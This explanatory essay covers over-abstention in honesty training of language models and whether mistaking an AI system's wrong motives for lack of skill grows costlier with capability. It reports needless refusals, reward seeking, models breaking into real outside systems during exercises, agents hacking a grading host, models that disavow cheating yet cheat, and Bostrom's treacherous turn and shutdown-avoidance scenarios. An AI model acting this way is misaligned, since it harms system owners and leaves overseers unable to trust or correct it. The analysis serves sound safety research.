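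In a few runs, training seems to have damaged the model's knowledge. One set of questions had an answer key so narrow that it rejected more than a third of the right answers. Four of the six Qwen runs that used it ended with a model that said "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer new questions, these models got 4% right, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Forcing an answer from a model that has learned only to refuse may exaggerate the loss. In Che and colleagues' test, however, the silent model kept nearly all of its accuracy on the easy questions. A developer whose model has gone silent therefore can't assume that its knowledge is intact.

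## How costly is over-abstention, and can it be repaired?

When a model says "I don't know" to a question it would have answered correctly, the user loses a correct answer. Abstention also prevents wrong answers, so a simple way to measure the tradeoff is to count the correct answers lost for each wrong answer prevented.

### The price of removing an error

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard competition maths problems. They used the usual reward for abstention training, with a different penalty λ for wrong answers for each copy. They tested every copy 16 times on each of 2,538 problems.

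| λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | – |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 2.95 |

The last column compares each copy with the first. At λ = 1, right answers fell by 0.87 points and wrong answers by 5.19, or 0.17 right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. Part of the drop in wrong answers comes from better formatting, because the paper counts unreadable answers as wrong and these became rarer. Excluding unreadable answers, the ratio is 0.23, which is still low.

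Removing the last few wrong answers loses more right answers per wrong one than the average suggests. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 removes another 2.48 points of wrong answers and loses 18.96 points of right ones, or 7.6 right answers for each wrong one. The extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than 7.6 right answers do good. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, the λ = 1 copy scores slightly better than the copy trained with λ = 5, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

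A model that abstained at random would lose a/(1 − a) right answers for every wrong one it avoided, where a is its accuracy. This ratio is 7.7 for the maths model, so even the λ = 10 copy did much better than random abstention. The ratio rises quickly with accuracy, from 0.25 for a model that is right 20% of the time to 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model on medical exam questions, half of which it got right. Abstaining at random would therefore lose one correct answer for every wrong answer avoided. The copy trained at λ = 1 lost 0.65 correct answers for every wrong one avoided. The copy trained at λ = 5 lost 0.89 and answered only 7% of the questions. At λ = 10, the model abstained on almost every question.

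### Who bears the cost

Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model knows the answer but declines to give it. The patient loses a few minutes if a pharmacy is open nearby, but in the middle of the night, with nobody else to ask, they may take a dangerous combination or skip a dose they needed. *TIAR* warns that abstention training in medicine could lead a model to withhold knowledge that could save a life.

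A wrong answer harms a patient who believes it. Abstaining is therefore less harmful than answering wrongly when mistakes are hard to spot or undo and the user can get help elsewhere. If the user can check the answer, as a programmer can by running a suggested fix, a wrong answer can do less harm than no answer.

These costs differ from user to user, but a developer usually trains with a single λ. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one maths model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. They also told 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would cost up to 100 points. None of the models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. Some did respond to the penalty on graduate-level science questions,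 where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at the highest one. Users may therefore get more caution by asking for it, but they can't rely on getting it.

Abstention does much less harm when the question passes to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the λ = 10 copy first, and passed it to the λ = 5, 2 and 1 copies in turn whenever a copy abstained. This chain got 88.54% right and 6.86% wrong, using 1.53 attempts per problem on average. The λ = 0 copy alone got about as many right but 11.44% wrong. However, the chain requires the developer to train and run several models.

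### Whether hedging helps

A hedged answer still gives the user some information, so it should be better than no answer if the hedges show which answers to doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether hedges do this in five models that anyone can download, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the key reference missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "might", which the prompt had not requested.

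The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A user who ignored every hedged answer would lose 36 right answers for every 64 wrong ones avoided, which is a reasonable trade-off, but would still be left with 75.3% of the wrong answers.

When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be chance. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Even so, the larger problem was that these models expressed too little doubt.

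Models might use these phrases consistently but in their own way, for example by saying "perhaps" when they are 90% confident. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use such phrases when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each phrase, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that used it.

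For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across question sets, but much of this consistency came from the gap between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but little from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly". The confidence measure also reflects consistency rather than truth, so a model that repeats the same mistake counts as confident.

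People may also respond badly when a model expresses doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help and saw its uncertainty displayed at different levels of detail. When the display marked individual tokens, people agreed with the model more. When it marked relations within the answer, they clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying on the model more. This gives us less reason to expect that a programmer who reads "I have not confirmed that this works" will run the program, though a plain sentence may work better than a coloured word.

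### Refusing for safety and refusing for ignorance

More capability can end refusals that happen because a model lacks a fact, since the model should start answering once it has the fact. It can't end refusals to give dangerous answers, which should continue however much the model learns.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied how both kinds of refusal work inside models. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. In each set, one question asked about something fictional, which the model couldn't know, and another asked about something real but sensitive. Each of these had a harmless, answerable counterpart. The difference in a model's internal activity between a refused question and its counterpart gives a direction that represents refusal.

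In six models, the directions for knowledge and safety refusals were similar, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds separated sharply only in the last layers of the network. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason. If so, the effects of training one kind of refusal can easily spread to the other.

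They also fine-tuned three models on both kinds in each order. For knowledge they used CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce over-abstention. The table shows right answers on TriviaQA, with the loss per error removed in brackets.

| Model | Before | Knowledge first, then safety | Safety first, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% | 57.5% (0.72) | 42.2% (1.83) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3% | 44.8% (0.02) | 41.1% (0.28) |
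| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2% | 67.5% (0.07) | 43.6% (3.04) |

The order affected other abilities too. Llama's score on school maths problems rose from 65.5% to 66.6% when safety came last, but fell to 35.3% when safety came first. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when safety came last, and 74.8% when safety came first.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers broadly if it comes first, but a better explanation may be that their safety data also taught the models not to refuse harmless requests. Llama trained only on knowledge refusals refused 59.6% of the harmless requests, and subsequent safety training reduced this to 15.2%. It may be best to finish with training against needless refusal, whatever else that training teaches.

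### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues, who explained the collapse into refusal, propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight given to being right. For a model that is right with probability q, the average score changes with c at the rate 2(q − c). It is therefore highest when the model reports c = q, its true chance of being right.

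The weight α matters because scoring calibration alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 0.3 averages 0.79, but it would score a perfect 1 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer and reported 0. With α = 2, the value Che and colleagues used, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate error still scores 1. With any α above 1, greater accuracy raises the average score.

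Abstention happens only after deployment, when whoever runs the model can hide answers below a chosen confidence. A hospital could set the threshold at 95% and a quiz app at 30% without retraining the model. Because the model never abstains during training, it keeps getting feedback about which questions it can answer.

Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on the same mix of questions that had made it abstain too often. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity in these tests, so they do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

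Mohamadi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that stated confidence works better than training a model to abstain directly. They trained a maths model to state its confidence, using a similar score, and hid its answers when that confidence fell below the appropriate threshold. This model matched the one trained to abstain when errors carried no penalty, but did worse when errors were penalised, especially heavily. They argue that a model trained to abstain has to learn only one boundary, while a calibrated model has to get the whole confidence scale right.

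The two results are compatible. The maths model was right 88% of the time, so answering every question still earned points on average at every penalty up to 5, and the theory of collapse does not apply there. Direct abstention training may be better for a model that is usually right, while a confidence report may be safer for one that is often wrong.

### A reward that varies with difficulty

*TIAR* keeps abstention in training but adjusts its reward. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the method calculates p, the share of attempted answers that were right. It then adds 1 − 2p to the normalised score of each abstention. If three of four attempts were right, p is 0.75 and each abstention's score falls by 0.5, whereas if only one was right, it rises by 0.5.

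Changing the reward itself raises the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakens the push towards the rare right answers. When the researchers tried this seemingly simpler fix, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The evidence for the method is weak. It beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets. The score combined the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions it made. If a coin toss decided each comparison, the method would win at least 17 of them 36% of the time. On one set that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of abstentions that were warranted rose from 92.0% to 95.8% for Llama but fell from 74.2% to 65.7% for Qwen.

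The design also works poorly for models that know little. If every attempt fails, p is 0 and abstaining gets an extra point, on top of the large boost it already receives in such groups. If all eight responses are abstentions, p can't be calculated, so the method makes no adjustment. It can therefore discourage needless abstention only while the model still attempts some answers.

### Checking answers against documents

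*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that honesty training can help a model that lacks knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on real users' requests. For each response, a second model searched a collection of relevant web pages for contradictions. The response scored 1 if the second model found none and 0 if it found any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scored 1.

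They then tested the model on PopQA, a set of factual questions that it mostly got wrong. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20.4% to 18.0%. The model therefore lost about 0.05 right answers for each wrong answer it avoided, compared with about 0.29 if it had abstained at random.

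The model also became more selective in longer answers. In its biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

This reward does not favour answering correctly over refusing, so a model that refused everything would get the maximum reward. Chen and colleagues relied on the KL anchor to preserve right answers, and they stopped training if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. With a weaker anchor, the model learned to earn the reward with short, uninformative answers. The method therefore needs careful supervision, despite the good result.

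The training added no knowledge. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every PopQA question, the model got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after. The grader used web pages to find errors, but the model was never given them. A user who asks a question the model now declines would still need a search engine, or a model that can use one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same limit with a different reward. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, one version of a small Qwen model cut its wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. A Xiaomi model cut its wrong answers from 51.1% to 12.4%, and its right answers stayed at 1.9%.

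The Xiaomi model did improve on TriviaQA, which supplied some of the training questions, from 36.5% correct to 43.3%. Most of that gain came late in training. In the first 40 steps, its errors dropped sharply while its accuracy barely moved, so a developer who stopped there would have a model that mainly abstained more often.

### How over-abstention hides

Developers hear much less about needless abstentions than about wrong answers. Users may discover that an answer is wrong and complain, but if they get "I don't know", they have no way to tell that the model could have answered correctly.

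Common measures of honesty can also hide over-abstention. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly on the firm's AA-Omniscience test. A model can lower this rate by declining questions it would have got right, because each one adds to the number of declined questions without adding to the number of guesses.

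A low rate is a good sign only if accuracy has not fallen. Suppose a model gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If training makes it decline another 10 questions that it would have got right, the rate falls to 30/70, or 43%, although the model makes the same number of errors. Its accuracy, however, drops from 40% to 30%.

The training curve is no more reliable, because average reward keeps rising during the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. Coverage gives a better warning, but one reading may not be enough. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with λ = 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy ones around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. A developer who looked only at step 80 would have mistaken a temporary drop in coverage for a collapse. With λ = 20, the model did end up abstaining on everything.

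The model's reasoning also doesn't show whether it was right to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on the puzzles, and in 59% the model cited time or effort, such as the puzzle taking too long. The explanations looked much the same whether the abstention had avoided an error or thrown away a right answer. On one puzzle that the λ = 0 copy always solved, the λ = 10 copy followed the same reasoning and gave up one step before the solution.

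The most direct check is to get answers to the questions the model declines. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the questions their maths models declined to the λ = 0 copy, which almost never abstains. It solved 34% of the problems the λ = 1 copy usually declined and 75% of those the λ = 10 copy usually declined.

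## Which error is worse as systems grow more capable?

A developer can make an over-cautious model answer and count the right answers it was withholding. Nobody has a similar way to count the harm from making a system with the wrong aim more capable, and the worst harm researchers fear has not happened. A simple mathematical model can still help compare the two errors, as long as nobody mistakes its numbers for measurements.

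### A cost model with invented numbers

Suppose a system has failed and its developer must choose between making it more capable and changing its motives through training. Let p be the probability that the failure is a motive problem. Let a be the loss from mistaking a motive problem for a lack of skill, and b the loss from mistaking a lack of skill for a motive problem, each measured against what would have happened had the developer chosen the right remedy.

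More capability is the wrong remedy only if the failure is a motive problem, so its expected cost is pa. Disposition training is wrong only if the failure is a skill problem, so its expected cost is (1 − p)b. Disposition training is the better bet when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which is the same as

p > b/(a + b).

If b is 1 and a is 9, the threshold is 0.1, so the developer should choose disposition training whenever the chance of a motive problem is above 10%. If a is 99, the threshold drops to 0.01. The table shows the expected losses for a failure with a 5% chance of being a motive problem.

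| a (with b = 1) | Disposition training is better above | Expected cost of more capability | Expected cost of disposition training | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without a test, the developer picks the remedy with the lower expected loss, which is more capability in the first row and disposition training in the second. A perfect test removes the risk of choosing wrongly, so its value equals that remedy's expected loss. This value only about doubles when a becomes 11 times larger, because the developer can always choose disposition training, whose expected loss never exceeds b.

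Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a test gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time, whatever the true cause. If a is 99, following the test has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × 99 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.59, which is lower than the 0.95 from ignoring it and always training the disposition. If a is 999, following the test has an expected loss of 5.09, so the developer would do better to ignore it. The break-even point is a = 171. The more harm a missed motive problem could do, the more accurate a test has to be before a developer can rely on it to rule one out. Investigators rarely know how accurate their diagnostic tests are, since they seldom know the true cause of a failure.

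The probability p is just as hard to estimate. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

### What goes into each cost

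The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends largely on how much damage each later failure does, how long the failures continue before someone notices, and how much of the damage people can undo.

Suppose a coding assistant that aims only to pass tests produces 20 bad fixes a week. Each wastes an hour of a user's time, the developer notices after 10 weeks, and better information could have saved half of the lost time. The avoidable loss is 20 × 1 × 10 × ½ = 100 hours. A stronger assistant with the same aim produces only 5 bad fixes a week. But people give it larger jobs, so each bad fix wastes 10 hours, and its work is convincing enough that the developer takes 40 weeks to notice. The avoidable loss is now 5 × 10 × 40 × ½ = 1,000 hours, ten times as much, even though the stronger assistant fails a quarter as often.

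The same three factors apply to b. A needless "I don't know" usually does little harm, and a developer who measures coverage can find the problem quickly and go back to an earlier copy of the model. But b also includes the harm from the original skill problem, which disposition training doesn't fix.

Failures can go unnoticed for months even when a company is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. The fourth happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic attributes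 the miss to its first search method, which would explain the delay without assuming that the model hid anything.

That delay also shows the limits of a clean record. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened during testing, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, but nobody knew about it when the review came out.

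A developer can easily withdraw a model, but it could not withdraw the malicious package that 15 outside systems had already installed. A mistaken diagnosis can also spread. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. If lawmakers had written rules based on the letter, correcting the mistake would have taken much longer.

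Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar breakdown to assess the danger from its own models, treating reversible and irreversible threats separately. It rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as only "somewhat likely" to be. These are a company's judgements about its own products, but they fit the idea that a motive problem does more harm when developers fail to recognise it.

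### The smarter the safer, up to a point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that mistaking an AI system's wrong motives for lack of skill becomes a worse error as systems grow more capable. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines AI systems running trains, cars and military drones. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a drone kills innocent people. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

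In this story, the investigators correctly diagnose each early failure as a skill problem, and more capability fixes it. Developers later make the mistake of applying the same lesson to a much more general system with the wrong aim. It behaves better and better in testing as its intelligence increases, so they release it. Bostrom uses the term "pivot point" for the moment when a strategy that had worked well begins to backfire.

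Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. A developer with that record would have good reason to treat the next failure as a lack of skill.

Bostrom gives two routes to the turning point. In the first, which he calls a treacherous turn, a system might deliberately behave well while it is weak and stop when it is strong. This requires planning. The second needs no deception at first. Suppose a system's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can only do that by giving useful answers and earning money. Once it can, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changed, but greater capability let it achieve that goal in a way nobody wanted. The larger agents in the traffic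 simulation did something similar on a very small scale when they parked cars on the ramp to raise the average speed.

Bostrom also describes a system that deliberately causes engineers to misdiagnose it. If it expects its successor to have a similar goal, it may not mind being shut down, and it might malfunction in a way that the engineers find interesting or reassuring. The engineers study the failure, believe they have learned something, and trust the next system more. This is speculation, and none of the incidents so far needs this explanation. But the scenario shows why *a* may grow faster than the harm from any single failure, since a capable enough system could also delay anyone noticing.

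*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on a website for alignment researchers, records an objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. Goertzel thought that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. If he is right, a system with the wrong aim should give itself away early, while it is still bad at pretending. The entry replies that many tasks reward greater capability, but few reward having exactly the same goals as people. Training may therefore produce strong abilities more easily than the right values.

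The incidents of 2026 give Goertzel some support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how an evaluation was grading them. They note that such behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their traces. That is reassuring about these agents, but the known cases are those where concealment failed or wasn't attempted, so they are weak evidence of how often a better-hidden wrong aim goes unnoticed.

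### Do skill failures fade while motive failures get worse?

A commenter on Mikulik's note about the two axes of robustness suggested that skill failures will go away as systems grow more capable, while motive failures will get worse. In the commenter's view, the distinction matters because a researcher who knows which kind of failure they are studying also knows whether time will help.

On any fixed task, skill failures become less common as systems grow more capable. In the MASK results, models trained with more computation knew more facts, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the skills used for AI research. But people give stronger systems harder tasks, so some skill failures shift to those tasks instead of disappearing.

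The second half has weaker support. Larger agents did worse on the true reward for five of the nine proxies that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tried, and later snapshots of o3 sought reward more strongly. But two recent models scored well on both accuracy and honesty in a small replication of MASK. Motive failures seem to worsen when training keeps rewarding the wrong thing, and developers can sometimes change what it rewards, but nobody has shown that these failures worsen with capability itself.

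The comparison between the errors can shift even if the number of motive failures stays the same. Suppose a system fails 100 times a month, 95 times from lack of skill and 5 times from a wrong motive. A stronger version removes nine tenths of the skill failures and none of the motive failures, leaving 9.5 and 5. The system fails far less often, but wrong motives now cause 34% of its failures, up from 5%. With a = 9, the right default response to an undiagnosed failure changes from adding capability to disposition training, although neither a nor b has changed. A developer who keeps the old default because it has always worked is making the mistake in Bostrom's story.

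### When low risk rests on low ability

If a is small today mainly because systems can't yet do much damage, it will grow as they improve. The clearest sign that this is the case comes from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's August 2026 report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

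In the cost model's terms, Jurkovic and colleagues were fairly confident that *a* was limited but much less confident that *p* was low. Their review was also fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Two weeks later METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to the company's data. The review again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment and colleagues add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. A judgement that risk is low because capability is limited therefore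 needs frequent renewal, and renewing it gets harder each time.

Anthropic's own assessment has moved in the same direction. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports. The first claim in the second report's argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation it lists is that abilities and dispositions could change suddenly with scale.

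Oversight could make up for growing ability. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

Skorburg observes that companies release language-model agents whose reliability lags far behind their peak ability. He thinks this gap protects people against an AI takeover for now, because an unreliable system would probably bungle the attempt, but he doesn't expect the gap to last. Fixing skill problems therefore carries some risk, even when the diagnosis is right. If the system also has an undiscovered wrong aim, each repair to its skill removes some of the clumsiness that kept the aim from doing harm.

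### Failures of competence can be just as urgent

Christiano defines alignment in a way that makes motive the urgent part of the problem and lets competence mostly wait. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that some competence problems are just as urgent. An AI system that wants to help may still be unable to work out what people value, or to protect them from manipulation by other AI systems.

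Dai gave several examples of harm that a well-meaning system could do. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could invent entertainments that some part of the human mind can't resist, like more powerful versions of addictive video games. Asked for moral advice, it could sincerely give arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In each case the system tries to do what people want but fails because it doesn't know enough, so these are problems of skill, and their effects could be permanent.

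Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety plan, had defended the division in the same discussion. He expected that a system with good motives would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should take no irreversible, high-impact action until they do. Most mistakes would then stay small enough to correct. He was less hopeful about defence against manipulation, which takes competence and can't wait while a system learns, but he thought that problem was further away.

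Dai replied that a system can't tell which actions are high-impact or irreversible without knowing a good deal about what people value. An action is reversible only if one can restore whatever mattered about the earlier situation. For a system that is very unsure what matters, almost any action, including doing nothing, might destroy something important. This reply is strong because caution protects people only if the system has the skill to know where to be cautious.

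Christiano conceded part of the point. He wrote that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems deserve priority, and that he did not find it obvious that alignment comes before the problems Dai had raised. He had already allowed that incompetence can threaten human existence when the stakes are high enough. He put motive first because he thought a malign failure could be catastrophic even without any other dangerous technology or situation.

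These arguments imply a higher b in the cost model. If an AI system running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, training it to be more honest won't make the line less likely to burn out. As people give AI systems more important work, unfixed skill problems do more damage, as do unfixed motive problems.

Higher stakes alone therefore don't make one error worse relative to the other. The threshold b/(a + b) depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a rises from 9 to 90 and b from 1 to 10, the threshold stays at 10%. Mistaking wrong motives for lack of skill becomes relatively worse only if motive failures become more harmful than skill failures at the same stakes, or harder to notice, or harder to undo.

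There are reasons to expect all three. Failures of skill have no consistent direction, so some will be harmless and many obvious, whereas a system with a wrong aim keeps working towards it. Training can also favour wrong aims that people fail to notice, since it removes the ones they catch. But Dai's examples are exceptions to all three. A persuasive but mistaken moral argument does great harm, may go unnoticed for decades and could be almost impossible to undo. Where a system gives advice about values or has to defend people against manipulation, it isn't safe to assume that b is the smaller cost.

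Accidents in capable systems complicate the comparison further because the people running the systems may be partly at fault. All four of Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration error. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many security experts see cases like these mainly as negligence by AI companies, while AI safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment. Both can be right, since the misconfiguration made the break-ins possible, but a less reckless model would have stopped when the evidence showed that its targets were real. Fixing only one of these problems would leave the other in place.

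### How strong is the evidence for catastrophic aims?

The largest estimates of the harm from mistaking wrong motives for lack of skill assume that a very capable system with the wrong aim would try to take control from humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad finds the support for this assumption weak. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means, such as power and resources, help with so many different goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them.

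Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that it will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

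A wrong aim can also be too small to threaten anyone, as when a system slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything humans would lose. Thorstad thinks the known examples fall far short of this. In one, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

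Thorstad also doubts that such mistakes will carry over to language models, which understand a great deal about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and train in more varied settings, they carry the wrong goal into new situations less often. If he is right, p should fall as capability rises.

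Part of his paper discusses a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define a situation's power as roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that a situation with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible outcomes. Shutdown leaves an agent only one future, so under most shuffles the agent does better by staying on.

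Suppose, for example, that shutting down leads to one outcome, staying on gives an agent a choice of three others, and all four have different values. There are 24 ways to assign the values. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18, or three quarters of cases.

Thorstad raises three objections:

1. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which is a long way from seizing control. An agent that wanted only to help people would also have a reason to stay on.
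2. Engineers could replace the off state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. This network offers many options, so by the same theorem most shuffles would favour entering it. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, then counting options was a poor way to predict its behaviour in the first place.
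3. Training does not shuffle values at random. Most shuffles of Thorstad's own values might have him robbing an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but it isn't mere luck that he prefers to help.

The third objection is the most important here. If training doesn't assign aims at random, the theorem leaves open which aims training favours. The experiments with human approval and with o3 suggest that it can favour looking right over being right, and pleasing the grader over pleasing the user. Those aims are far less extreme than world domination, but training did not produce them by chance.

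GPT-4o's answers show that it can identify what people would want, which is a skill, but they are weak evidence about its motives. The cheating models that METR described in 2025 also disavowed cheating when asked but cheated anyway. Anthropic had to revise its diagnosis of the hacking incidents because it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Thorstad also tested only one model, and it was already old when his paper appeared, which he partly acknowledges by calling it far from the best.

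He claims that more varied training makes wrong goals rarer. This fits the CoinRun agent better than it fits a reward-seeking model, because variety alone does not correct that model's aim.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold nearly the opposite view. In *The Problem*, they argue that an AI system surpassing humans in every respect would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethal. If they are right, *a* is close to unlimited for such a system. Thorstad's paper gives good reason not to infer that an agent with a wrong aim would disempower humanity unless someone supplies the missing steps, but it does not show that those steps are false.

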